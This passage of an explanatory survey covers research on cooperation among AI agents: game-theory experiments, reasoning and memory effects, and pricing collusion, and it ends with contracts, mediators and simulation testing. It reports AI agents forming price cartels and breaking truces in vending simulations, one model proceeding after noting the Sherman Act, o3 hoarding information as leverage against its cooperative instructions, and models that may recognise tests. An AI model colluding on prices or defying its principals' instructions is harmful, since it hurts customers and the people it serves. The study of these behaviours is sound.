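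Taking away the story also takes away whatever made cooperation worth choosing, so this result doesn't prove that the story had been hiding the temptation. A model that wants to prevent an accidental war has a reason to limit autonomous weapons, and that reason disappears when only numbers for two anonymous players remain.

The version that keeps the story and adds the numbers is a better test. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, adding numbers made the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less common. The drop was between 15 and 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models. GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. If these four had been cooperating because they couldn't work out the payoffs from the story, they should have cooperated less once the payoffs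 were spelled out. The models that did change may have noticed a temptation to defect that they had missed, or the numbers may just have made the story look like a textbook exercise.

Textbooks usually recommend defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma and reciprocating in a repeated one. A model trained on them can give either answer without working it out, so apparent gains in reasoning may be better recall. Li and Shirado withheld the number of rounds from their models partly because the models might have learned that cooperation is best in repeated games. In the October study, all three of the newer models cited tit-for-tat to explain some of their moves. Recall would also explain why recent models in the CoopEval benchmark defected in single encounters with or without reasoning. It can't easily explain perfect scores in the harmony game, where defecting, the textbook answer to the single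 prisoner's dilemma, is wrong.

### Filling in a missing goal

Neither of the two 2025 studies gave the models a goal, so the models had to choose whether to earn points, be fair or help the group. Li and Shirado said only that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction were uncertain, and Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately omitted a goal.

When GPT-4o had to reason in five steps, one of its plans began by clarifying the objective and ended with the instruction to "ensure self-interest", which the prompt hadn't asked for. Reasoning gave the model a chance to notice the temptation not to cooperate, but also a chance to adopt an aim that made the temptation matter. The experiment can't separate these two effects. A cleaner experiment would state the aim, for example by telling some models to maximise their own points and others to maximise the group's, and then vary the amount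 of reasoning. If reasoning reduced cooperation only when no aim was stated, failure to notice the temptation would not explain why models cooperate more when they reason less.

Companies that deploy agents usually give them a goal. If the goal is to maximise the agent's own earnings, cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played only once is a mistake, and better reasoning would correct it. The fear that capability destroys cooperation is most clearly justified in this case, though the instruction has already removed every motive except earnings.

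### Withholding help that costs nothing

Giving agents a cooperative goal isn't always enough to make them cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. An agent could ask for a piece and send any piece it had. Sending was free, and the sender kept its own copy. All the agents had instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed, sending everything others asked for and submitting each task as soon as it was finished.

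OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17 per cent of that, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79 per cent. General capability, measured by rating on a public leaderboard, had almost no correlation with a model's result.

To find out where o3 went wrong, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time:

| | o3-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
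|---|---|---|---|
| The agents do everything themselves | 50% | 17% | 79% |
| The system sends whatever an agent asks for | 92% | 95% | 89% |
| The system asks for whatever an agent needs | 17% | 15% | 99% |

o3 did almost perfectly when sending information was automated, so it understood how to ask for information and submit tasks. It did very badly when requests were automated, because the agents still had to decide whether to send the information. In 39 per cent of its private reasoning, o3 wrote explicitly about withholding information or using it as leverage. It described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way.

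Even a completely selfish agent had no direct reason to refuse, and the instructions gave a clear reason to agree, so temptation can't explain this failure. o3 acted as if it were bargaining with rivals in a market, although the game had no market. If o3 misread the game, this was a kind of strategic blindness that destroys cooperation rather than sustaining it. Or o3 may have understood the instructions and not followed them. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of what a task was worth, almost tripled o3's output. Spelling out the best procedure raised it by 83 per cent.

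Yadav and colleagues also attribute o3-mini's 17 per cent in the last row to withholding, but the model answered 95 per cent of requests when the agents did everything themselves. It is unlikely to have become unwilling to help just because the system made the requests instead of another agent. It may have handled the many automatic requests badly, in which case the test measures competence as well as willingness.

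### When looking ahead would help

Shared resources are the clearest case in which weaker models fail to cooperate because they reason too little. In GovSim, a simulation first published in 2024, agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the resource starts at 100 units. Each agent takes as much as it chooses, and what is left doubles, up to 100. If fewer than 5 units remain, the resource collapses.

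Suppose five agents each take 10 units from a shared stock of 100. The remaining 50 doubles back to 100, so they can do the same in all 12 rounds and get at least 120 each. If each takes 20 in the first round, the stock is gone and they get nothing more. Agents told to maximise their own long-run harvest should be able to see which is better. But according to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the original models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. In later work, agents that explicitly considered future consequences did better.

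More recent reasoning models can make a similar mistake. *SODE* (2026) found that they often calculated the payoff from a single turn and defected, although continued cooperation would have given them a higher total payoff. When the prompt described the game as long, a reasoning model cooperated at a high, steady rate with generous partners, and its score for distinguishing between partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80. The same description made little difference to a model without reasoning. The reasoning model could evidently reason about the future, but had not done so until the prompt drew attention to it.

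*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds of a game, although remembering more should make an agent better at reciprocating. Seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds, and the number of past rounds they could see varied from none to 80. The models were told to maximise their total reward in the long run and knew that another round would follow with a probability of 99 per cent, so they had good reason to cooperate with a partner that reciprocated. Cooperation declined as memory grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80.

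In those extra rounds, the agents found old defections rather than a temptation. If a partner defects once, an agent with a two-round memory no longer sees it after two rounds, while one with an 80-round memory keeps seeing it, along with every act of retaliation that followed. The content of the agents' memory mattered more than its length. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds with invented records of cooperation, all five models they tested cooperated much more, even though the prompts covered just as many rounds.

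Reasoning often made this worse. In the game with the largest effect, when Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 rounds, it cooperated 7 per cent of the time with reasoning and 100 per cent without it. The reasoning traces suggest that agents used the extra steps to list past defections, which made it easier to justify defecting again.

More capable models were sometimes better at overcoming this. Some of the stronger ones cooperated at high rates even though they mentioned defection in up to 90 per cent of their traces. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round with an 80-round memory, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B mostly defected. But in the public goods game both contributed about 5 per cent of the time or less, so greater size alone wasn't enough to produce cooperation.

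Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round memory, its cooperation rate rose from 50 per cent to almost 100 in that game, and from 35 per cent to 100 in a trust game it hadn't trained on. They conclude that looking ahead protects cooperation. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Testing it against a partner that always defects would help settle this, because a model that really looks ahead should stop cooperating.

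### What textbook games can tell us about deployed agents

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that they apply to agents that buy supplies or share computing time. The games are much simpler than such work, and descriptions of them appear in the models' training data. Small changes in wording can reverse a model's choice. Many models don't pursue any goal consistently enough for "cooperation" to mean what it means for a person or a company. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

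The last worry is hard to rule out. Cobben and colleagues had another model check reasoning traces for signs that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass it. The checker found such signs in only 0.34 per cent of cases, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The other worries are well founded if the aim is to forecast how often agents will cooperate. The benchmark can't be used for that, because most of the cooperation on it disappears when the story is removed.

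Simple games can still help identify causes, as the experiments with invented memories, automated requests and the harmony game did. Those findings don't depend on the game resembling a real workplace, but someone would have to check that the same causes operate there.

The two companies that share a computing cluster could run such a check on a new booking agent. They could first ask it to calculate how much it would gain by hoarding hours if the other agent retaliates and if it doesn't. If it gets both answers right and still gives hours back when no retaliation is possible, its cooperation doesn't depend on overlooking the gain. If it starts hoarding after doing the calculation, its earlier cooperation probably depended on not having calculated the gain. The companies would need to repeat the test whenever either changed the model or its instructions.

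## Are high prices among AI agents enforced or a mistake?

Agents that set prices, like the booking agents, may cooperate only because they have never calculated how much they would earn by defecting. Suppose two sellers compete in the simulated market that most of the experiments below use. Each unit costs them 1, and a seller that undercuts its rival wins many, but not all, of the rival's customers. If both charge 2, each earns 33.3 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.80 for a round, it earns 42.1 and the other earns 23.7.

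Whether the cut pays overall depends on what the other seller does next. If it does nothing, the first seller has gained 8.8 and can do the same again. If it starts a price war, and both charge the competitive price of about 1.47 for just one round, each earns 22.3 in that round. The first seller then loses 11, more than it gained. A more capable seller should therefore cut its price when the other won't respond and keep it unchanged when a price war would follow. As agents improve, high prices that rest on a mistake should fall, but those backed by a credible threat may not.

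### The first evidence from language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first reported prices above the competitive level among language-model agents. They had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used to test Q-learning programs. They instructed each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation. Each agent saw the prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. The agents could not communicate with each other, and nobody told them how sales depended on price.

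The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the Nash level. Under the first version, total profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. When asked, agents given that version consistently said that undercutting sells more. They already knew this, so the difference in wording changed only what they paid attention to.

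To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. The agent then charged more, by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival cut its own, especially under the first version. Fish and colleagues concluded that the agents both feared retaliation and retaliated.

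There is better evidence that agents fear a price war than that they would retaliate against a price cut. The rewritten notes show that worrying about a price war makes an agent charge more, but not that its rival would start one. Prices can also move together without any threat, because even a seller that cares only about today's profit usually does best to lower its price a little when a rival lowers its own.

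Price levels also depend on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first version of the instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. Under the second version, the average price was below the Nash price.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

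Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for retaliation. They copied a running market, including every agent's history, notes and future random draws. They forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, then let both markets continue. Apart from some randomness in how the models run, any later difference in the rival's behavior between the two markets is a response to the cut.

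Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced agent drops to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1. A seller that cares only about current profit would match between 0.29 and 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore call a response punishment only when it is above that range and the cut is unprofitable.

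Two further checks test whether an outcome only looks like collusion. The first uses placebos, which are agents that can't be colluding, such as a trader with no rival or an agent told that only the current round counts. If a placebo reaches the same outcome, fear of retaliation can't explain it.

The second check changes the currency unit so that every price and cost is ten times larger. This changes nothing real, so a seller that understands the market should multiply its price by ten. One small model had learned to add a fixed markup of half a unit to its cost. With a cost of 1, it charged 1.50, close enough to the Nash price of 1.47 to suggest that it understood competition. With a cost of 10, it charged 10.50, far below the Nash price of 14.73, so the earlier match was a coincidence.

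The test detected punishment in agents already known to punish. When one Q-learning program in the pricing game cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the program that cut first lost money. The same type of program also played a trading game in which two speculators earn the most in total if both hold back. Programs that valued future profits went 86 per cent of the way from the Nash outcome to the cartel outcome. But when the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily, its rival didn't react, and the forced program's profit rose by 23 per cent of what a competitive trader earns in a round.

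Programs that ignored the future had no reason to fear retaliation, yet they held back even more. The cause was the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had found, which disappeared when the programs also learned what their other options would have earned. In both games, the programs ended up closer to the cartel's prices or trades than to the Nash ones, but only the sellers were enforcing this outcome.

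### Ready-made language models rarely punish

Of the nine pricing agents that ran on ready-made language models without instructions to punish, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, did so. It matched a 10 per cent price cut in full, but not when told that only the current round counted.

Even GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like results in only two of eight sessions. Its average price was above the monopoly price, yet its profits averaged only 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Prices can thus be well above the Nash level without the sellers gaining much, which makes it easier to reconcile these sessions with those of Fish and colleagues, who report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu's sessions were also shorter, at 100 rounds, and two of them ended with prices still falling.

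The other models mostly followed rules that depended little on the market. When Alibaba's Qwen3-8B set prices, changing the currency moved them from far above the monopoly price to just below it. When it traded, it placed orders of nearly the same size whether there was little random trading or a lot, which looked fiercely competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in the other. GPT-5.5, which Tran and Yu tested only as a trader, adjusted its orders and stayed near the Nash level in both markets.

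The models' written statements were a poor guide to their behavior. Several wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. A model instructed to care only about the current round still tended to follow its rival's last price, the pattern that Fish and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of punishment.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 behaved as we would expect if more capable agents stopped colluding by mistake but could still collude through threats. But the comparison is weak because one model traded and the other set prices.

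### How a small model came to enforce high prices

Tran and Yu also trained small models by *reinforcement learning*, which makes the choices that earned more become more frequent. Before training, the smallest model charged so much that it earned only 13 per cent of the competitive profit. The researchers trained separate versions against different rivals and then paired each version with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run of each type, with a cost of 1:

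| Trained against | What the model learned | Price against its copy | Copy's response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | To add half a unit to its cost | 1.50 | None |
| A rival that copied its last price | To keep its price high | 2.00 | None |
| A rival that often undercut it | To copy the rival's last price | 2.00 | Matched it in full |

The last two pairs charged the same price and earned the same profit, about 1.5 times the competitive level, so someone who saw only their prices could not tell them apart. In the middle row, the model had learned not to cut its price because its training partner always matched cuts. Its copy doesn't match them, so a cut would raise its profit by 8.8, as in the opening example, or 39 per cent of a competitive round's profit. Like Alice and Bob in the ten-round dilemma, the two sellers cooperate because each wrongly acts as if the other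 would punish a price cut. Either seller could discover the mistake by trying one cut.

In the bottom row, a seller that cut its price by 10 per cent lost an amount equal to 18 per cent of the profit from a competitive round. The model had learned to match cuts only to limit its losses against a cheat, but matching also protected the high price when the model met its copy. A seller can therefore enforce a high price without understanding that it is doing so. A highly capable rival would have a good reason not to make a 10 per cent cut against such a seller.

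This kind of enforcement appeared in only four of nine runs, two of them narrowly, and it failed to deter small cuts. A price of 2.00 is slightly above the monopoly price of about 1.93, so a matched cut of up to 5 per cent pays because it brings both sellers closer to their most profitable price. A 20 per cent cut loses money.

A price war would have deterred the cheating rival and earned the model more than matching did, but none of the language models learned this unaided. In each run, the smallest model responded to cheating about 40,000 times but tried a price war only 5 to 23 times, too few to learn from. When the researchers forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned to wage them in all four runs, but in three of those runs it did so only in circumstances like those in which it had been forced. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to wage price wars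 in 49 of 50 runs, with thirty times as much experience.

A model that could work out the value of a price war in advance would not have to discover it by chance. Greater capability could therefore create enforcement, which these small models lacked, as well as remove the mistakes that keep prices high.

The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and trained for at most a few hundred steps. With only nine runs, the true rate of enforcement could be between 14 and 79 per cent. The test forces a one-round price cut, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. GPT-5.2 was the only leading model that Tran and Yu tested as a seller with long reasoning, and its notes to itself may have contributed to its behaviour.

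### What an agent sees and how it sets prices

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show that two agents can behave differently because of how a firm deploys them. They studied a harsher market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller, so the Nash price is close to cost. Most standard learning programs end up at that price. Excluding one bandit algorithm that tends to keep prices high, 20 of 21 pairings were competitive after ten million rounds. Pairs that could work out what every other price would have earned reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds.

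Two language-model agents could keep prices high when each read the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and posted one price every round. In another arrangement, each agent read only a summary of past results. Every 25 rounds it chose a set of probabilities, and a program used them to draw its prices. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price. A simple search program could reproduce their behaviour by giving more weight to recently profitable prices and rarely trying higher ones.

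The difference makes sense if high prices depend on agents reading each other's moves. A rival can more easily follow a seller that posts one price and holds it, and can notice a cut immediately if it sees every price. Both are harder when prices are random or the rival sees only summaries. Agents sometimes passed up a profitable undercut because they expected it to lower the rival's later prices, which suggests they understood the repeated game to some extent. But that expectation may be as mistaken as the one in the middle row of the table above, and we can't tell from high prices alone.

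When the researchers paired agents that were set up differently, one would set a high price and the other would learn to stay just below it. The first sometimes lowered its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Both could charge more than cost without ever settling on a price, so the high prices in these markets don't fit neatly as either enforced or a mistake.

### Four companies' models in one market

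Real competitors may well buy their pricing software from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers compete for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies with little or no reasoning. The instructions were a shortened form of the first version that Fish and colleagues used. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the table, sellers' profits and customers' benefits are both on scales that run between those two outcomes:

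| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit (0 = Nash, 1 = monopoly) | Benefit to customers (0 = monopoly, 1 = Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

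Some of these high prices were mistakes. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers settled at 3.00, the price they had all opened with, and each earned less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. GPT-5 Nano's prices drifted upwards without settling, and its sellers also earned less than the competitive profit. In both cases, sellers and customers would have been better off at the monopoly price. More capable agents might therefore first lower prices to the monopoly level, and whether prices fell further would depend on enforcement.

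The Claude and Gemini sellers that did earn high profits seldom enforced their high prices. After round 30, Claude sellers responded to 18 per cent of new undercuts by cutting their own prices, and Gemini sellers to 22 per cent. Yet sellers had a large incentive to undercut, since one that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round.

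The most likely explanation is that these sellers stopped looking for a better price too soon. They may also have learned to be cautious in the first 30 rounds, when both models responded to about half of all undercuts. These figures come from undercuts that happened during play, so they measure retaliation less cleanly than forced cuts do.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini started with high prices, and the markets it shared with Claude or DeepSeek tended to settle at high prices too. But the sellers that followed Gemini earned more than it did. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79, and this six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the extra monopoly profit to DeepSeek.

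A more capable Gemini seller would presumably notice this. It could then undercut in turn, which would help customers, or start to answer every undercut, which might turn an accidental high price into an enforced one. Lee's experiment doesn't show which it would do, because the experiment used cheap models with minimal reasoning. The differences for particular mixtures are also uncertain, because each mixture was run only 20 times.

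### Agents that can make agreements

None of the sellers so far could talk to each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then congratulated itself that its "pricing coordination worked".

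Later Claude models also colluded on prices, to varying degrees. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models. The company's next post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the difference.

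In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks on a simulated San Francisco street, each buying them at $1.50 a bottle. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and gave it a good chance of taking customers from both rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

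These agents kept prices high deliberately. They proposed agreements because they saw that everyone would earn more, and broke them because cheating would earn them even more. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. The agreements often lacked enforcement. Agents that understand the gain from cheating will keep to a minimum price only if breaking it has consequences or if they want to keep their word.

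The simulation may also encourage cheating. For at least Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to the web page *Andon Labs*, which quotes Anthropic's report on that model. An agent that has to outperform its rivals gains little from a price that raises everyone's profits equally. The people whom Andreoni paid by rank were in a similar position. Agents that only had to earn money for their owners might keep their agreements longer.

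### What this means for customers

As with the speculators' learning bias, customers benefit when agents correct the mistakes that keep prices high. A better agent could earn more than the sellers stuck at 3.00 or the pairs deterred by a punishment that nobody would carry out.

Customers can't count on more capable agents to cut prices where rivals really do match cuts, as GPT-5.2 and some of the small trained models did, because a better agent would see that a cut would be unprofitable. The vending agents fall between the two cases because they already understand why a cartel is profitable but haven't learned to punish cheating. If they did, customers would lose the low prices they now get when truces break down.

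The two kinds of high price may need different remedies. Garra tested three remedies on the DeepSeek sellers. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but didn't bring them all down to the Nash level. Charging the sellers for the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to that level under the wording that had produced the highest prices. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect, lowering prices below the Nash level for a three-seller market.

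A warning had only a weak effect, which fits with Opus 5 recognising the legal problem and carrying on. Damages make high prices less profitable, so they should work at least as well on an agent that understands its incentives as on one that doesn't.

A competition authority could find out whether high prices are enforced or a mistake by forcing a price cut in a simulated copy of the market, as Tran and Yu suggest for agents already in use. The authority would need access to every seller's agent, including the history and notes it works from, because Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that the same model could behave differently given different information.

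## Cooperation that holds when every agent understands the incentives

Sellers that know exactly what a price cut would earn can still keep their prices high if a cut brings a costly response. Useful cooperation can last for the same reason. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four arrangements that could sustain it among AI agents told to maximise their own points:

- **Repetition:** two agents meet again and again, and each sees what the other did.
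- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round, and each sees its new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a third party move for them, and it announces in advance what it will do.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

All four change what an agent can expect to get by defecting, without hiding the temptation to defect or relying on the agents to be kinder. With the payoffs used so far, repetition works only if the chance of another round is at least one third.

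### A mediator and a contract at work

Take a single prisoner's dilemma with those payoffs, and add a mediator. If both agents delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. The table shows what Row gets:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Row cooperates** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Row defects** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

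Delegating never earns Row less than defecting, and it earns 2 points more if Column delegates too. Row doesn't have to trust Column, because the mediator defects for Row if Column stays out. On the shared computing cluster, the operator could be the mediator. It would give back both companies' spare hours if both let it book for them, and hoard for one company if the other didn't join.

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose both agents agree that whoever cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, it ends with −1 + 2 = 1 and the defector with 3 − 2 = 1:

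| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating now earns Row 1 point more than defecting, whatever Column does, so the dilemma is gone. Any payment above 1 point would work, because defecting gains only 1 point. Both agents have a reason to accept the contract, since without it they would both defect and get 0.

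Tewolde and colleagues leave ordinary talk off their list because agents still earn more by defecting after they talk. A promise would not change that without a payment behind it. For example, the vending agents agreed on a minimum price and then undercut it.

The paper's main theorem is that if an outcome is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each of the four arrangements can support that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. The threats in that equilibrium are credible, meaning that the players would want to carry them out if necessary. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. Reputation also needs records that include a partner's past partners, because otherwise an agent that defected to punish a cheat would look like a cheat itself.

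The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because agents that expect everyone to defect can still defect under any of the arrangements. With the mediator above, for example, Row gets 0 against a defector whether it delegates or defects, so it gains nothing by delegating.

### What six models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested the arrangements in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns.

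The fourth was the traveller's dilemma, here a game between two sellers who each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the lower-priced seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns that lower price minus 2. Two sellers at 5 earn 5 each, but if one drops to 4 while the other stays at 5, it earns 6. The same incentive to undercut leads both from 4 to 3 and then from 3 to 2.

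The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0% means that the models earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% what they would if everyone cooperated:

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
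|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, past partners' records too | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without an arrangement such as a contract or mediation, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated with any regularity. The others nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Contracts and mediation recovered most of the losses from defection.

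Repetition worked well in the trust game (89 per cent) and the prisoner's dilemma (77 per cent) but poorly in the pricing game (36 per cent) and the public goods game (33 per cent). Its success also depended on keeping the same partner. When partners changed every round, the average fell from 59 per cent to 32 per cent, and to 23 per cent when the models saw the fuller records that the theorem requires.

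The models seem to have had trouble interpreting these records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to use because they make the new incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to interpret a record before acting on it.

Weaker models did worse than stronger ones with a mediator. GPT-4o scored 24 per cent, while the two versions of Gemini scored 85 and 87. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best action but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". The models usually justified their choices by citing their own payoffs, so their cooperation doesn't seem to depend on failing to notice the temptation to defect.

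The last column shows a simulation in which users switch to whichever model earns more. The six models start out equally common, and over 1,000 steps those that earn more become more common. With no arrangement, this switching destroys cooperation by driving out GPT-4o, which the other models exploit. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the models that use the arrangement badly, and cooperation becomes nearly universal.

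This is good evidence that self-interested models can sustain cooperation, but the simulation only selected among six existing models, none of which had been trained to exploit the arrangements. Tewolde lists stronger and more strategic agents among what remains to be tested. The ranking could also change with other designs. For example, a reputation system that gave agents instructions for judging a record might do much better.

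Contracts can also move points from one agent to another. Gemini without reasoning scored 114 per cent with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored 56 per cent, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice.

### Programs that read each other

People can use all four arrangements too. Software has some further options, because others can read it, copy it and run it.

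Suppose two companies each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both companies submit this program, each gets a payoff of 2. If one company submits a different program, the other company's program defects, and the company that switched gets at most 0. Neither company gains by changing its program, even when both fully understand the incentives.

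Exact matching is fragile because one extra space in either program's text would end cooperation. A program could instead simulate the other to predict its choice. But if both do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in 2019. Each program cooperates outright in, say, 5 per cent of cases, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its answer. Every simulation then has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 on average. The last program cooperates, and every program before it copies that answer. If a company submits a program that always defects, it gets 3 when the other program cooperates outright and 0 the rest of the time. That averages 0.15, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation.

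*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a 2023 paper, points out that full transparency is often unrealistic. People can't predict what a language model will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it. A company could have a short, readable program choose its agent's final move, but the other company would still need proof that this program was the one running.

### Simulating the other agent

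*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simpler case, in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble invest it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble takes Alice's $100,000 and the $50,000 profit. Without simulation, Alice expects theft and keeps her money in the bank.

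Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a test environment and see what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Bobble programs the AI to steal with a probability of 7 per cent. Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. Neither can do better:

- **Alice:** testing saves her $100,000 in 7 per cent of cases, which is worth exactly the $7,000 she pays. She makes $16,250 on average whether she tests or not.
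- **Bobble:** stealing succeeds one time in six and brings in $150,000, an average of $25,000. Honesty earns the same.

Alice and Bobble are both better off than if Alice had kept her money in the bank. If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would run it just as often, because that depends on how much Bobble is tempted to steal. But Bobble would steal only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice would make $23,750.

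Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off when it uses few enough resources and lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They assume that a player who learns the other's move then does whatever is best for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma that always means defecting, so the simulating player can't be trusted either, and one-way simulation doesn't help. Two programs that respond to each other, however, can cooperate in that game.

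Simulation can also make both players worse off. In another of their examples, two partners can start a business that earns each 100. One keeps her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means prison, so the other leaves the account alone. But if he can simulate her cheaply, he can learn the password and steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. Their cooperation depended on him being unable to predict her, even though both understood the game perfectly.

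Testing an agent in simulation works only if the agent can't tell the test from the real situation, and Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI improves. The agent's owner could also supply a fake program or change the real one after the test.

### Agents that decide alike

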